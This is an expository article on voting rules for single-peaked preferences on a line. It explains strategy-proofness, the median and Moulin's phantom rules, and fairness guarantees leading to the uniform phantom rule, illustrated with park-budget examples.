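# Fairness in Social Choice under Single-Peaked Preferences: The Rules and Their Fairness Properties

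## Single-peaked preferences, voting rules and what fairness can mean

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a decision. The options may have no natural order, like candidates for a job, but often they lie on a line, like tax rates, road budgets or thermostat settings. People then tend to have a favourite point and to like other points less the further they are from it in either direction. When they do, the group can use rules under which nobody ever gains by lying about what they want. There are many such rules, and they differ greatly in how they treat people, so a group that wants a fair one must decide what it means by fair.

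### Peaks on a line

A housemate who likes a room best at 20 degrees will normally like 22 less and 24 even less, and will also like 18 less and 16 even less. Economists call this kind of preference single-peaked. It has one favourite point, the peak, and of two options on the same side of the peak, the person prefers the nearer one. The definition doesn't compare options on opposite sides, so someone with a peak at 20 may prefer 17 to 21, perhaps because they worry about the heating bill. Some work on fairness also assumes that people care only about distance from their peak, not direction. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021) make this assumption in *Proportionality-based Fairness and Strategyproofness in the Facility Location Problem*, so the distance from a person's peak to the outcome measures how badly the outcome suits that person.

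Not every preference over a line is single-peaked. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%, whose second choice is 70% and whose third is 40%. The politician's preference falls between 20% and 40%, then rises again towards 70%. A preference is single-peaked exactly when, for every number k, the person's k best options form an unbroken stretch of the line. The politician's best two options do not, because 40% lies between them. Such preferences are unusual but can be reasonable. A parent might most want the town to build a good school but prefer spending nothing to building a bad one, since a bad school costs money and the family would still pay private fees.

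### Rules, and voters who misreport

A rule is a function that takes everyone's reported preferences and returns an outcome. Suppose three voters must decide what share of a town's surplus goes to a new park, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and their peaks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. An obvious rule is the average, which gives 1.2/3 = 0.4. If the voter at 0.1 reports 0 instead, the average drops to 1.1/3, or about 0.37. Both outcomes are above 0.1, so by single-peakedness this voter prefers the nearer one, 0.37, and gains by misreporting. The voter at 0.2 could also gain by reporting 0, which would lower the outcome from 0.4 to 0.33, and the voter at 0.9 could gain by reporting 1, which would raise it from 0.4 to 0.43.

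A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting. This must hold for every preference a voter may have and every combination of reports from the others, so nobody needs to guess what the others will do. The average rule is not strategy-proof. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh) gives several reasons to care about this. One concerns fairness, because when misreporting can help, well-informed voters cast more effective votes than everyone else.

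Two further conditions concern the outcome itself. Unanimity requires that if all voters have the same peak, the rule chooses that peak. Efficiency requires that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. When the group takes one common decision on a line, the efficient outcomes are exactly those from the lowest peak to the highest. Moving from a point above every peak down to the highest peak makes every voter better off, while any move from a point between the lowest and highest peaks takes the outcome further from one of them. Efficiency implies unanimity, because when all voters share a peak, that peak is the only efficient outcome. Efficiency is a weak guide to fairness, since for the three residents it allows any outcome from 0.1 to 0.9.

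### Why the line helps

In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that no voting rule is safe from misreporting when preferences are unrestricted. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, independently in 1975, proved what is now the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a group uses a deterministic rule to choose one of three or more options, and its members may rank the options in any order. Then the rule always picks the favourite of one fixed voter, or there is some option it never picks, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

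The theorem assumes that voters may rank the alternatives in any order. Strategy-proofness has to hold for every preference a voter might have, so excluding any preference removes some possible manipulations. Single-peakedness excludes many preferences, and the theorem's conclusion no longer follows.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered a committee that votes on every pair of motions and adopts the one that beats all the others, if there is one. With unrestricted preferences, there may be none. If one member ranks a over b over c, a second b over c over a, and a third c over a over b, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Each option in this cycle is somebody's last choice. Single-peaked preferences rule out such cycles, because the middle one of three points on a line is never anybody's last choice. Black showed that a majority winner then always exists and that it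 is the median peak, the middle one when voters are ordered by their peaks.

In the residents' example, the median peak of 0.2 beats every other share in a majority vote. The voters at 0.1 and 0.2 both prefer it to any higher share, such as 0.5, and the voters at 0.2 and 0.9 both prefer it to any lower share, such as 0.15. The same argument works for any odd number of voters, because the median voter and everyone on one side always form a majority. With an even number, no option between the two middle peaks can lose a majority vote.

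The median is also strategy-proof, as Dummett and Farquharson noticed. The voter at 0.1 would prefer an outcome below 0.2, but any report below 0.2 leaves the median unchanged, and a report above 0.2 raises it. Similarly, the voter at 0.9 would prefer a higher outcome but can only leave the median unchanged or lower it. The voter at 0.2 already gets their preferred outcome. Elkind and colleagues give a more general argument that does not rely on the line. Suppose option a beats every other option by majority, and a voter who prefers b to a misreports to get b. This voter was not part of the majority that prefers a to b, so that majority remains after the misreport, and b cannot become the majority winner.

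Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described a whole family of strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences, the phantom rules, which take the median of the voters' peaks together with some points fixed in advance. There is also a result in the other direction. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, study two rules that, on a line, amount to "choose the lowest peak" and "choose the highest peak". They prove that, provided every option is the favourite under some possible preference, both rules are strategy-proof only if all the possible preferences are single-peaked. The proof considers a voter whose peak is t but who prefers a distant option a to an option b that lies between a and t. Suppose a is the lowest of the three points and everyone else's peak is b. "Choose the lowest peak" then returns b, but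 if the voter pretends that a is the favourite, it returns a, which the voter prefers.

All of this holds only as far as people's preferences are single-peaked. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) starts from the observation that, in practice, voters' preferences need not be.

 

A resident with a peak at 0.9 might want a proper park or else next to nothing, and so prefer 0.1 to 0.2. By reporting 0, this resident lowers the median of the three reports from 0.2 to 0.1, and gains. A town could refuse ballots that have a valley, but Conitzer and Walsh point out that this only forces voters with such preferences to misreport them. Black's conclusion also does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*.

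### One outcome for all, or a share for each

Under the median, the outcome is 0.7 away from the peak of the voter at 0.9, but only 0.1 and 0 away from the other two peaks. Moving the peak at 0.9 to 0.3 or 1 would not change the outcome. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) count this as a strength in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*. They borrow from statistics the idea that a few extreme observations should not sway an estimate. They prove that, for an odd number of voters, the median is the only efficient rule that has this stability and whose outcome never loses a majority vote, whatever the voters think of options away from their peaks. The voter at 0.9 may well object to this stability. Whether the objection is fair depends on the notion of fairness, and the best-known notion does not help settle this.

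That notion applies to divisions, not to common decisions. In a common decision everyone lives with the same outcome, such as one park or one tax rate, while in a division each person receives their own share. Suppose three colleagues must divide all of one unit of work, and their preferred amounts are again 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. These add up to 1.2, so not everyone can have their peak. *One-dimensional mechanism design* (Moulin, 2017) treats both problems as cases of one model, in which each person cares about a single number of their own. In a common decision the numbers must all be equal, and in a division they must add up to a fixed total.

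A division is envy-free if no one prefers another person's share to their own. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, stress the advantage that each person compares shares by their own preferences, so nobody has to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's. Suppose the three colleagues get 0, 0.1 and 0.9. This division is efficient because nobody has more than their peak, so giving one person more work means giving less to someone who already has no more than they want. But the first colleague, whose peak is 0.1, would prefer the second one's share. Equal thirds are envy-free but inefficient, because the first two want less work and the third wants more, so a transfer would please all three. The uniform rule, which gives each person their peak or a common limit, is both efficient and envy-free.

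For the park, every choice is envy-free because all residents receive the same outcome. Even 1 passes, though all three residents prefer 0.9, and so does a rule that always picks one resident's favorite outcome. Aziz and colleagues leave envy-freeness out of their study for this reason, and both *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) and *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) use guaranteed shares instead.

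Ebadian and colleagues try to preserve the idea behind envy, that one person does badly because another counts for too much. In their version, a voter has a complaint against another if some other outcome would more than double the first voter's utility and hurt nobody but the second. If utility is 1 minus the distance to the outcome and the park is at 0.2, the voter at 0.9 has a utility of 0.3 but no such complaint, because any larger park hurts both of the others. Their group version allows a complaint against the two others together, but requires the voter's utility to more than triple. The voter at 0.9 now has a complaint, since a park at 0.9 would raise this voter's utility from 0.3 to 1. With the park at the average, 0.4, the same voter starts from 0.5 and cannot triple it. The group version therefore distinguishes the two outcomes, but it needs a numerical scale of utility, which envy-freeness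 does not.

Other notions of fairness for a common decision are more direct. One is that every vote counts equally, whoever casts it. Another is that the outcome never lands at the far end of the scale from a lone voter, and another is that a minority whose members agree gets a say in proportion to its size. If the voters belong to known groups, such as districts or age bands, fairness can mean that each group is sure of some influence. It can also mean limiting how far the outcome lies from the person it suits least, or requiring that when some voters change their minds or new ones join, the others all gain or all lose together. Where people receive shares of their own, it can mean that nobody would rather have somebody else's.

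## Equal treatment of voters: the median and other phantom rules

Anonymity is the standard formal version of the idea that every vote should count equally. A rule is anonymous if its outcome depends on which preferences people report and not on who reports them. In symbols, f(Rσ(1), ..., Rσ(n)) = f(R1, ..., Rn) for all reports R1, ..., Rn and any reshuffling σ of the voters. Suppose the residents who want to spend 0.1 and 0.9 of the surplus on the park swap ballots. The ballots are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so an anonymous rule must return the same outcome. The median rule is anonymous, but a rule that always picks one particular resident's favourite is not.

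*Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) describes anonymity as widely accepted but minimal. How minimal it is depends on which rules satisfy it, and Moulin (1980) identified those rules among the strategy-proof rules on a line.

### Phantom rules

Moulin's phantom rules add n−1 fixed points to the n voters' peaks and take the median of them all. Border and Jordan (1983), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, treat such points as the fixed ballots of imaginary voters. There are 2n−1 ballots in total, an odd number, so the median is unique.

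With three residents, the rule uses two phantoms. If the phantoms are at 0 and 1, the ordered list is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1 and the outcome is 0.2, the ordinary median. If both phantoms are at 0, the list is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and the outcome drops to the lowest peak, 0.1. The table shows these two choices of phantoms and three others, along with the outcomes when each resident wants either nothing or everything.

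| Phantoms | Peaks 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | One peak at 1, two at 0 | Two peaks at 1, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (the median) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 (the lowest peak) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 (the highest peak) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Phantoms also ensure a single median when the number of voters is even. Two housemates who want 18 and 21 degrees have no single middle peak. Black dealt with this by giving one person the power to break ties, which violates anonymity. A phantom at 20 degrees settles the choice without favoring either housemate. They get 20 if their peaks are on opposite sides of it, the higher peak if both want less than 20, and the lower peak if both want more.

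Every phantom rule is anonymous because the median depends only on the list of numbers. It is efficient because the median is the nth number from either end and there are only n−1 phantoms, so at least one real peak lies at or below the outcome and at least one lies at or above it. It is strategy-proof for the same reason as the ordinary median.

No group of voters can misreport together in a way that benefits every member. If several voters all prefer some higher outcome, their peaks all lie above the current one. Raising their reports changes nothing, and lowering them cannot raise the outcome. Moulin noted that his theorems therefore still hold if "strategy-proof" also rules out joint misreports that benefit every member of a group.

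Moulin's main result is that a rule is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences if and only if it is a phantom rule. Without the efficiency requirement, the same result holds with n+1 phantoms instead of n−1, provided that the rule uses only the voters' peaks. The two extra phantoms allow rules that limit the outcome. For example, with three residents and phantoms at 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the outcome is the residents' median peak, but never less than 0.3 or more than 0.6. If all three want 0.1, they still get 0.3, so the rule is not efficient.

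### Why there are no others

The proof begins with a single voter under any strategy-proof rule that uses only peaks, with everyone else's reports held fixed. By changing their own report, the voter can reach some outcomes and not others. Strategy-proofness means the voter must always get their favourite reachable outcome, since otherwise they would gain by sending the report that leads to it.

The outcomes a voter can reach form an interval. Suppose instead that the voter could reach 0.3 and 0.6 but nothing in between. One person with a peak at 0.45 might prefer 0.3, and another with the same peak might prefer 0.6. Because the rule uses only peaks, both would get the same outcome, and one of them would gain by misreporting.

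The other voters' reports determine a lower limit α and an upper limit β. The outcome is the voter's own peak x if it lies between these limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, writes this as min{β, max{x, α}}, which is also the median of x, α and β. For the resident at 0.9, whose neighbours want 0.1 and 0.2, the ordinary median gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.2. With phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1/3, so this resident gets 1/3.

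Because of clipping, voters can't change the outcome by exaggerating their peaks. If a voter's peak lies above the outcome, the outcome is already at the upper limit of what their ballot can achieve, so reporting 1 would change nothing. Likewise, a voter whose peak lies below the outcome could report 0 without changing it. Border and Jordan call rules with this property uncompromising. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) use the property in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* to move ballots to the ends of the scale.

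Suppose the rule chooses y for a given set of reported peaks. Changing every report below y to 0 and every report above y to 1, one at a time, leaves the outcome at y. If nobody's peak is exactly y, every report is now 0 or 1, and under an anonymous rule the outcome depends only on how many voters report 1. Let q(k) be the outcome when k voters report 1 and the rest report 0. The n+1 numbers q(0), ..., q(n) never fall as k grows, because raising a report never lowers the outcome.

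The phantoms are the n+1 numbers q(0) to q(n). If k voters have peaks above y and the other n−k have peaks below it, then y = q(k). The n−k peaks below y and the k+1 phantoms from q(0) to q(k) make n+1 values at or below y. The k peaks above y and the n−k+1 phantoms from q(k) to q(n) make n+1 values at or above y. There are 2n+1 peaks and phantoms in total, so y is their median.

Now suppose y is somebody's peak, with b voters' peaks above y and e voters' peaks exactly at y. Moving the e peaks at y to 0 cannot raise the outcome, so q(b) is at most y. Moving them to 1 cannot lower it, so q(b+e) is at least y. Again, n+1 values lie at or below y and n+1 lie at or above it.

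Under an efficient rule, q(0) must be 0 and q(n) must be 1, since all voters agree in those profiles. These two phantoms cancel each other out in the median, which leaves n−1. The last two columns of the table therefore repeat the remaining phantoms, which are q(1) and q(2) for three residents.

### Phantoms as majority requirements

The phantoms therefore give the outcome when k voters want one extreme and everyone else wants the other. They also determine how many voters it takes to move the outcome past any given point. The outcome is at or below a point x exactly when at least n of the 2n−1 ballots, counting phantoms, are at or below x. If m phantoms lie at or below x, then n−m voters at or below x are enough to keep the outcome from going above x, and it takes m+1 voters above x to move it past x.

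With three residents and phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, one resident can push the outcome up to 1/3, two can push it up to 2/3, and all three are needed to push it further. Under the ordinary median, two residents are enough to push it to any point.

Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, use this to turn every phantom rule into a sequence of votes. The group starts from the lowest amount and votes on successive increases until one fails, with the required majority rising along the way. Some American tax laws work like this. Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by a simple majority, but needs three quarters for larger increases up to 5%, and anything above that goes to a referendum. A council of 100 members could copy the first two steps with 50 phantoms at no increase, 24 at the inflation rate and 25 at 5%. It would then take 51 members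 to raise the tax at all and 75 to raise it by more than inflation.

The same authors look for the phantoms that maximize expected total utility. When voters' incomes are about as unequal as in Western democracies, a majority requirement of roughly two thirds is close to optimal.

### Voters with unequal power

Without anonymity, the strategy-proof rules that use only peaks are the min-max rules. Such a rule has a parameter a(S) for every set S of voters, including the empty set, so there are 2^n parameters. Adding voters to a set never raises its parameter. The outcome is

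min over all sets S of max{a(S), the highest peak in S}.

For each set of voters S, the rule takes the larger of the parameter a(S) and the highest peak in S. For the empty set, it takes the parameter alone. The outcome is the smallest of these values. The parameter a(S) is the outcome when everyone in S reports 0 and everyone else reports 1. In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) interpret the parameters as a distribution of power among coalitions. If all members of S report peaks at or below a(S), the outcome cannot exceed a(S), whatever the others report.

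Suppose that one of the three residents owns the land, and the town agrees that the other two cannot bring the park below 1/2 without the owner's support. The rule sets a(S) to 1 for the empty set and for each resident alone, to 1/2 for the two non-owners together, and to 0 for every set that contains the owner and at least one other resident. With the same three ballots, the outcome is 0.5 if the owner's peak is 0.9, but 0.2 if the owner's peak is 0.1 and a neighbour's is 0.9.

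At the extreme, a(S) is 0 whenever S contains one particular voter and 1 otherwise, which makes that voter a dictator. Some groups deliberately choose a milder inequality. In 1954 the consortium of companies that produced Iran's oil adopted a weighted rule for setting the country's annual output. Each company voted for a level, and the consortium chose the highest level such that companies holding at least 70% of the shares had voted for that much or more.

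Anonymity requires a(S) to depend only on the size of S. This reduces the number of parameters from 2^n to n+1, and Weymark proves that the min-max formula then becomes the median of the peaks and n+1 phantoms. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) explains that a phantom rule depends only on how many voters have peaks below each point, while a min-max rule can also depend on who they are. Rules that are anonymous only within each district or age band fall between the two, and they matter for the guaranteed shares of groups.

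### What the theorems assume

Moulin considered only rules that use peaks, but a ballot could carry more information. A voter with a peak at 0.5 may prefer 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, and some strategy-proof rules use that preference. Massó and Moreno de Barreda give an example in which the town decides by majority vote whether to build the whole park (1) or nothing (0), with ties going to 0. This rule is anonymous and strategy-proof, but two voters with the same peak may vote differently, so it is not a phantom rule. It is also inefficient, since residents who all want 0.5 still get 0 or 1.

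Barberà and Jackson (1991), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions for Economies with Pure Public Goods*, dropped Moulin's restriction and described all the strategy-proof rules on a line. These rules resemble Moulin's but add tie-breaking for voters who have two equal favorites among the possible outcomes. Such ties can occur only when there is a gap in the possible outcomes, as between 0 and 1 in the park vote. Weymark proves that a strategy-proof rule uses only peaks exactly when its possible outcomes form an unbroken stretch of the line.

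Unanimity leaves no gaps in the set of possible outcomes, since a unanimous rule chooses any point that is every voter's peak. Achuthankutty and Roy (2017), in *On Single-peaked Domains and Min-max Rules*, prove that a unanimous and strategy-proof rule must be efficient and depend only on the voters' peaks, even if the set of possible single-peaked preferences differs from voter to voter. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) accordingly states Moulin's theorem with just three conditions: the phantom rules are the only anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences.

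The theorem also assumes that voters may have any single-peaked preference. Excluding some of these preferences may make more rules strategy-proof, and Achuthankutty and Roy show which can be excluded without this happening. With a finite list of options, the unanimous and strategy-proof rules are exactly the min-max rules if and only if every voter's possible preferences are all single-peaked and include, for any two neighbouring options, one preference that ranks the first option top and the second next, and another that ranks them the other way round. With ten options, 18 of the 512 single-peaked preferences can be enough for each voter.

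One such restriction, common in work on fairness, is the assumption that people care only about distance from their peak. On a continuous scale, some rules are strategy-proof for these symmetric preferences but not for all single-peaked ones. One example, for a single voter, is the rule that returns 1/4 for reports up to 1/2 and 3/4 for higher ones. A voter who cares only about distance gets the nearer of the two points by reporting truthfully, and so has no reason to lie. But a voter with a peak at 3/8 who dislikes low outcomes might prefer 3/4 to 1/4, and would then gain by reporting 7/8.

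Massó and Moreno de Barreda show that every new rule follows a min-max rule, except that when the min-max outcome falls into certain gaps, the new rule returns the nearer edge of the gap. This is useful when some options are unavailable, such as thermostat settings between two notches. But if voters' peaks may lie in a gap, the rule cannot be unanimous, and so cannot be efficient. If the rule must be anonymous and efficient, only Moulin's phantom rules remain, so assuming that voters care only about distance from their peaks adds no new rules of that kind.

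### What anonymity leaves open

Equal treatment of voters rules out dictators and privileges for landowners, but it still leaves many rules to choose from. In June 1991, for example, the 658 members of the German parliament chose among four options for where to put the capital of the reunited country. Gershkov and colleagues calculate that a vote of this size allows 47,698,420 different anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rules, one for each way of distributing 657 phantoms over four options.

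One of the remaining rules chooses the lowest peak. If 99 of 100 voters want to spend the whole surplus on the park and one wants to spend nothing, the town spends nothing. The rule is anonymous because the outcome would be the same whichever voter wanted to spend nothing. Anonymity prevents a rule from favoring particular voters, but allows it to favor certain positions on the line. People who tend to want low spending would therefore do well under this rule year after year.

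A group could also require a rule to treat the two ends of the scale alike, so that if every voter changed their report from x to 1−x, the outcome would change from y to 1−y. A phantom rule meets this condition exactly when its phantoms lie symmetrically around 1/2. This excludes the lowest-peak rule but allows the median when the number of voters is odd. Whether the condition is reasonable depends on the decision. Nebraska's tax law is designed to protect taxpayers from increases but not from cuts, so it violates the condition.

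Even with this condition, a majority can decide the outcome alone. Suppose 51 of 100 voters have their peak at 0 and the other 49 at 1. The median is 0, the same as if all 100 had their peak there, and the 49 are as far from their favourite as the scale allows. If two of the 51 move their peaks to 1, the median jumps to 1, and the 49 voters still at 0 are now the ones as far as possible from their favourite. Other anonymous rules with symmetric phantoms respond less abruptly. The rule with all 99 phantoms at 1/2, which reappears in connection with solidarity, gives 1/2 in both cases. The uniform phantom rule, which spreads its phantoms evenly, gives 0.49 and then 0.51.

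### The case for the median

The strongest argument for the median is Black's result that no other outcome can beat it in a majority vote. Any phantom rule that departs from the median sometimes chooses an outcome that most voters would reject in favour of another. In the example with 51 voters at 0, a majority would vote to replace 0.49 with 0.

The median also minimises the total distance between the outcome and the voters' peaks. Moving the outcome slightly to the right brings it closer to every voter whose peak lies further right and moves it the same amount further from everyone else. At or beyond the median, at least as many voters lose as gain from such a move, so the total distance cannot fall. The same holds for moves to the left. In the park example, the total distance is 0.8 at the median of 0.2 and 1.0 at the average of 0.4.

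Gershkov and colleagues trace another argument to a letter that Francis Galton wrote to *Nature* in 1907. Galton considered a jury assessing damages and a council fixing a sum of money. He objected that taking the average would give cranks influence "in proportion to their crankiness". He thought the middlemost figure was open to the least objection, since as many people think it too high as too low. The argument is persuasive when ballots are estimates of a correct figure, because an extreme estimate is then probably a mistake. It is weaker when residents vote on the size of a park, because the 49 who want a large one are not mistaken, and there are too many of them to dismiss as cranks.

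The median minimizes the total distance to voters' peaks, but this argument for it is less decisive than it sounds. If 51 voters have their peak at 0 and 49 have theirs at 1, the total distance is 49 at the median and 49.98 at an outcome of 0.49. Choosing the median reduces the total by about 2%, but leaves each of the 49 voters 1 away from their peak instead of 0.51.

The result also depends on counting every unit of distance alike. If large distances hurt disproportionately, adding up squared distances is more natural, and the sum is then 49 at the median and 24.99 at 0.49. Assuming that all positions of the voters' peaks are equally likely, Jennings and colleagues find that the uniform phantom rule, rather than the median, has the smallest expected sum of squares of any strategy-proof rule.

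## Guarantees for individuals and for like-minded minorities

When 51 of 100 voters want to spend nothing and 49 want to spend everything, the median outcome is to spend nothing. The group could instead guarantee that the outcome will never be too far from any voter's peak, and give voters who agree with each other a stronger guarantee, in proportion to their number.

Aziz and colleagues motivate such guarantees with a shared budget. Suppose n residents have each paid an equal part into a fund, and the town must decide what share to spend on a park this year and what share to save. If the town spends the whole fund, a resident who wants no park would be better off withdrawing their 1/n and saving it. If the town spends nothing, a resident who wants to spend everything could withdraw their 1/n and build a small park. Any outcome between 1/n and 1−1/n removes both complaints. Ten residents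 who agree could threaten to withdraw 10/n together. A related idea in cooperative game theory is the core, the set of outcomes from which no group could gain by breaking away.

### Four guarantees

Individual fair share guarantees every voter an outcome within 1−1/n of their peak, where n is the number of voters and outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1. With three voters the limit is 2/3, so a voter with a peak at 0.9 is guaranteed an outcome of at least 0.23. The guarantee matters only to voters with peaks below 1/n or above 1−1/n, because every possible outcome is already within 1−1/n of any other peak. The idea goes back to Hugo Steinhaus, who in 1948 asked how to cut a cake so that each of n people gets a piece worth at least 1/n of the whole to them.

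Proportionality applies only when every peak is at 0 or 1. The outcome must then be the fraction of voters at 1, which is also the average of the peaks. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) introduced the condition for dividing a budget among projects. In its example, each family wants all of a city's education money to go to its own neighborhood school. A rule that minimises total distance to the peaks gives everything to the most populous district, while a proportional rule splits the money by population. With two schools, this is a decision on a line because the first school's share determines the second's.

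Unanimous fair share extends the individual guarantee to groups. If s voters have the same peak, the outcome must be within 1−s/n of it. Aziz and colleagues introduced proportional fairness, which also covers groups whose peaks differ. If the peaks of s voters span a distance r, the outcome must be within 1−s/n+r of each of those peaks.

Proportional fairness implies unanimous fair share, since voters with the same peak span a distance of 0. Unanimous fair share in turn implies individual fair share when applied to a single voter and unanimity when applied to all n voters. It also implies proportionality. If k voters have their peak at 1 and the other n−k at 0, the outcome must be within 1−k/n of 1 and within k/n of 0, so it must equal k/n.

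None of these implications holds in reverse. Suppose three residents have peaks at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the town chooses 0.66. This outcome satisfies unanimous fair share because no two residents have exactly the same peak and each is within 2/3 of the outcome. Under proportional fairness, however, they form a group of three spanning 0.02, so the outcome must lie within 0.02 of each of them. Individual fair share, proportionality and unanimity are independent of one another. For example, a rule that always returns 1/2 satisfies individual fair share but neither of the other two.

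The guarantee could not always be met if the allowance r were halved. Suppose one voter has a peak at 0, 98 have peaks at 0.5 and one has a peak at 1. The peaks of the 99 lowest voters span 0.5, so with half the allowance the outcome could be at most 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 from the voter at 0. The 99 highest voters would likewise need an outcome of at least 0.74, so no outcome would satisfy both groups.

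### Protecting each voter

The median violates individual fair share. If n−1 voters have their peak at 0 and one has a peak at 1, the median is 0 (for three or more voters), which is as far from the lone voter as the scale allows. Many strategy-proof rules do satisfy individual fair share. Aziz and colleagues show that a rule is strategy-proof, unanimous, anonymous and satisfies individual fair share if and only if it is a phantom rule whose n−1 phantoms all lie between 1/n and 1−1/n.

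By Moulin's theorem, the first three conditions leave only phantom rules. When n−1 voters are at 0 and one is at 1, as before, the outcome is the lowest phantom. The lone voter must be within 1−1/n of the outcome, so the lowest phantom must be at least 1/n. Swapping the two ends shows that the highest phantom is at most 1−1/n, so all the phantoms must lie in this interval.

Conversely, suppose all phantoms lie in the interval. If the outcome also lies there, every point of the scale is within 1−1/n of it. If the outcome lies above 1−1/n, it lies above all n−1 phantoms. Since it is the nth lowest of the 2n−1 peaks and phantoms, it must be the lowest peak. Every voter's peak is then between the outcome and 1, less than 1/n from the outcome. The case where the outcome lies below 1/n is symmetric.

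For two voters, the interval shrinks to a single point, so the only such rule has its phantom at 1/2. For three, both phantoms must lie between 1/3 and 2/3. A rule with both phantoms at 1/2 qualifies, as does one with phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, but the ordinary median and the rules that choose the lowest or highest peak do not.

For each of the four conditions, Aziz and colleagues find another rule that satisfies the other three, so all four are necessary. Without strategy-proofness, a group could choose the midpoint between the lowest and highest peaks. Without unanimity, it could always choose 1/2. Without individual fair share, it could put every phantom at 0. Without anonymity, a rule for three voters could choose 1/3 when a lone voter is at 1, or slightly more when that voter is one particular person.

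Individual fair share is a weak requirement in a large group. With 100 voters, the phantoms may lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. The constrained median rule stays as close to the ordinary median as the condition permits. It puts half of the phantoms at 1/n and half at 1−1/n, with any odd one at 1/n. The outcome is the median peak if that lies between these two points. If the median peak is below 1/n, the outcome is 1/n or the highest peak, whichever is lower. If the median peak is above 1−1/n, the outcome is 1−1/n or the lowest peak, whichever is higher. When 51 of 100 voters want 0 and 49 want 1, this rule gives 0.01, which is hardly better for the 49 than the median's 0.

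### Protecting groups leaves one rule

Guarantees for groups narrow the choice much further. The uniform phantom rule places its phantoms at 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n−1)/n. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is the only strategy-proof rule that satisfies unanimous fair share, the only one that satisfies proportional fairness, and the only one that satisfies both proportionality and unanimity, although these three requirements differ in strength.

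Uniqueness needs only the weakest of the three, proportionality with unanimity. Suppose first that the rule is anonymous, so that it is a phantom rule. When k voters have their peak at 1 and the others at 0, a phantom rule returns its kth phantom from below. Proportionality requires this outcome to be k/n, so the kth phantom lies at k/n for every k from 1 to n−1.

The theorem does not assume anonymity, and Aziz and colleagues prove in a long lemma that it follows from the other conditions. The min-max formula gives a shorter proof. A unanimous and strategy-proof rule is a min-max rule, and its parameter a(S) is the outcome when the voters in S report 0 and everyone else reports 1. Proportionality fixes this outcome at 1−|S|/n, where |S| is the number of voters in S. The parameters therefore depend only on the size of each set, so the rule is anonymous. Giving one landowner extra power would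 violate proportionality in some cases where every voter reports 0 or 1.

The uniform phantom rule satisfies proportional fairness. Take any group of s voters, and suppose the outcome y lies above all their peaks. Since y is the nth lowest of the 2n−1 peaks and phantoms, at most n−1 of them lie below it. The group's peaks are s of these, so at most n−1−s phantoms lie below y. The phantom at (n−s)/n is therefore at or above y. This means y is at most 1−s/n, and no member of the group is further than that from y. The same argument works when y lies below the group. If y lies within the group's span, every member is within r of it. The rule thus keeps each member within the larger of 1−s/n and r, which is slightly better than the sum of the two that proportional fairness allows.

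Jennings and colleagues define the same rule without phantoms. The outcome is the largest y such that at least a fraction y of the voters want y or more. For the residents with peaks at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the outcome is 1/3, because one resident in three wants at least that much and any higher figure would need the support of more than one. A 30% minority that wants a large park can therefore always bring spending up to 30%, but no further without other voters' support.

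Jennings and colleagues also prove that, if voters may have any single-peaked preferences, the uniform phantom rule is the only strategy-proof and proportional rule, even without assuming unanimity. Aziz and colleagues need unanimity because they assume that voters care only about distance from their peaks. Their counterexample is a rule for two voters that returns 0 if both peaks are at most 1/4, 1 if both are at least 3/4, and 1/2 otherwise. The rule is proportional, and a voter who cares only about distance cannot gain by misreporting. But it violates unanimity, because two voters who both want 0.2 get 0. It does not contradict the result of Jennings and colleagues, because it is not strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences.

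### How researchers arrived at the rule

Several people found the uniform phantom rule while working on different problems. Andrew Jennings proposed it in a 2010 doctoral thesis under the name linear median. Aziz and colleagues trace it, indirectly, to Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy's 2005 article on voting by averages, where the rule describes the result when everyone votes strategically.

In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) reached the rule with evenly spaced phantoms through a problem in statistics, estimating a population's mean from samples supplied by people who each try to pull the estimate towards their own value. They asked whether any other truthful estimator comes closer to the mean than the sample median does. Evenly spaced phantoms keep the outcome closer to the average in the worst case than any other placement does.

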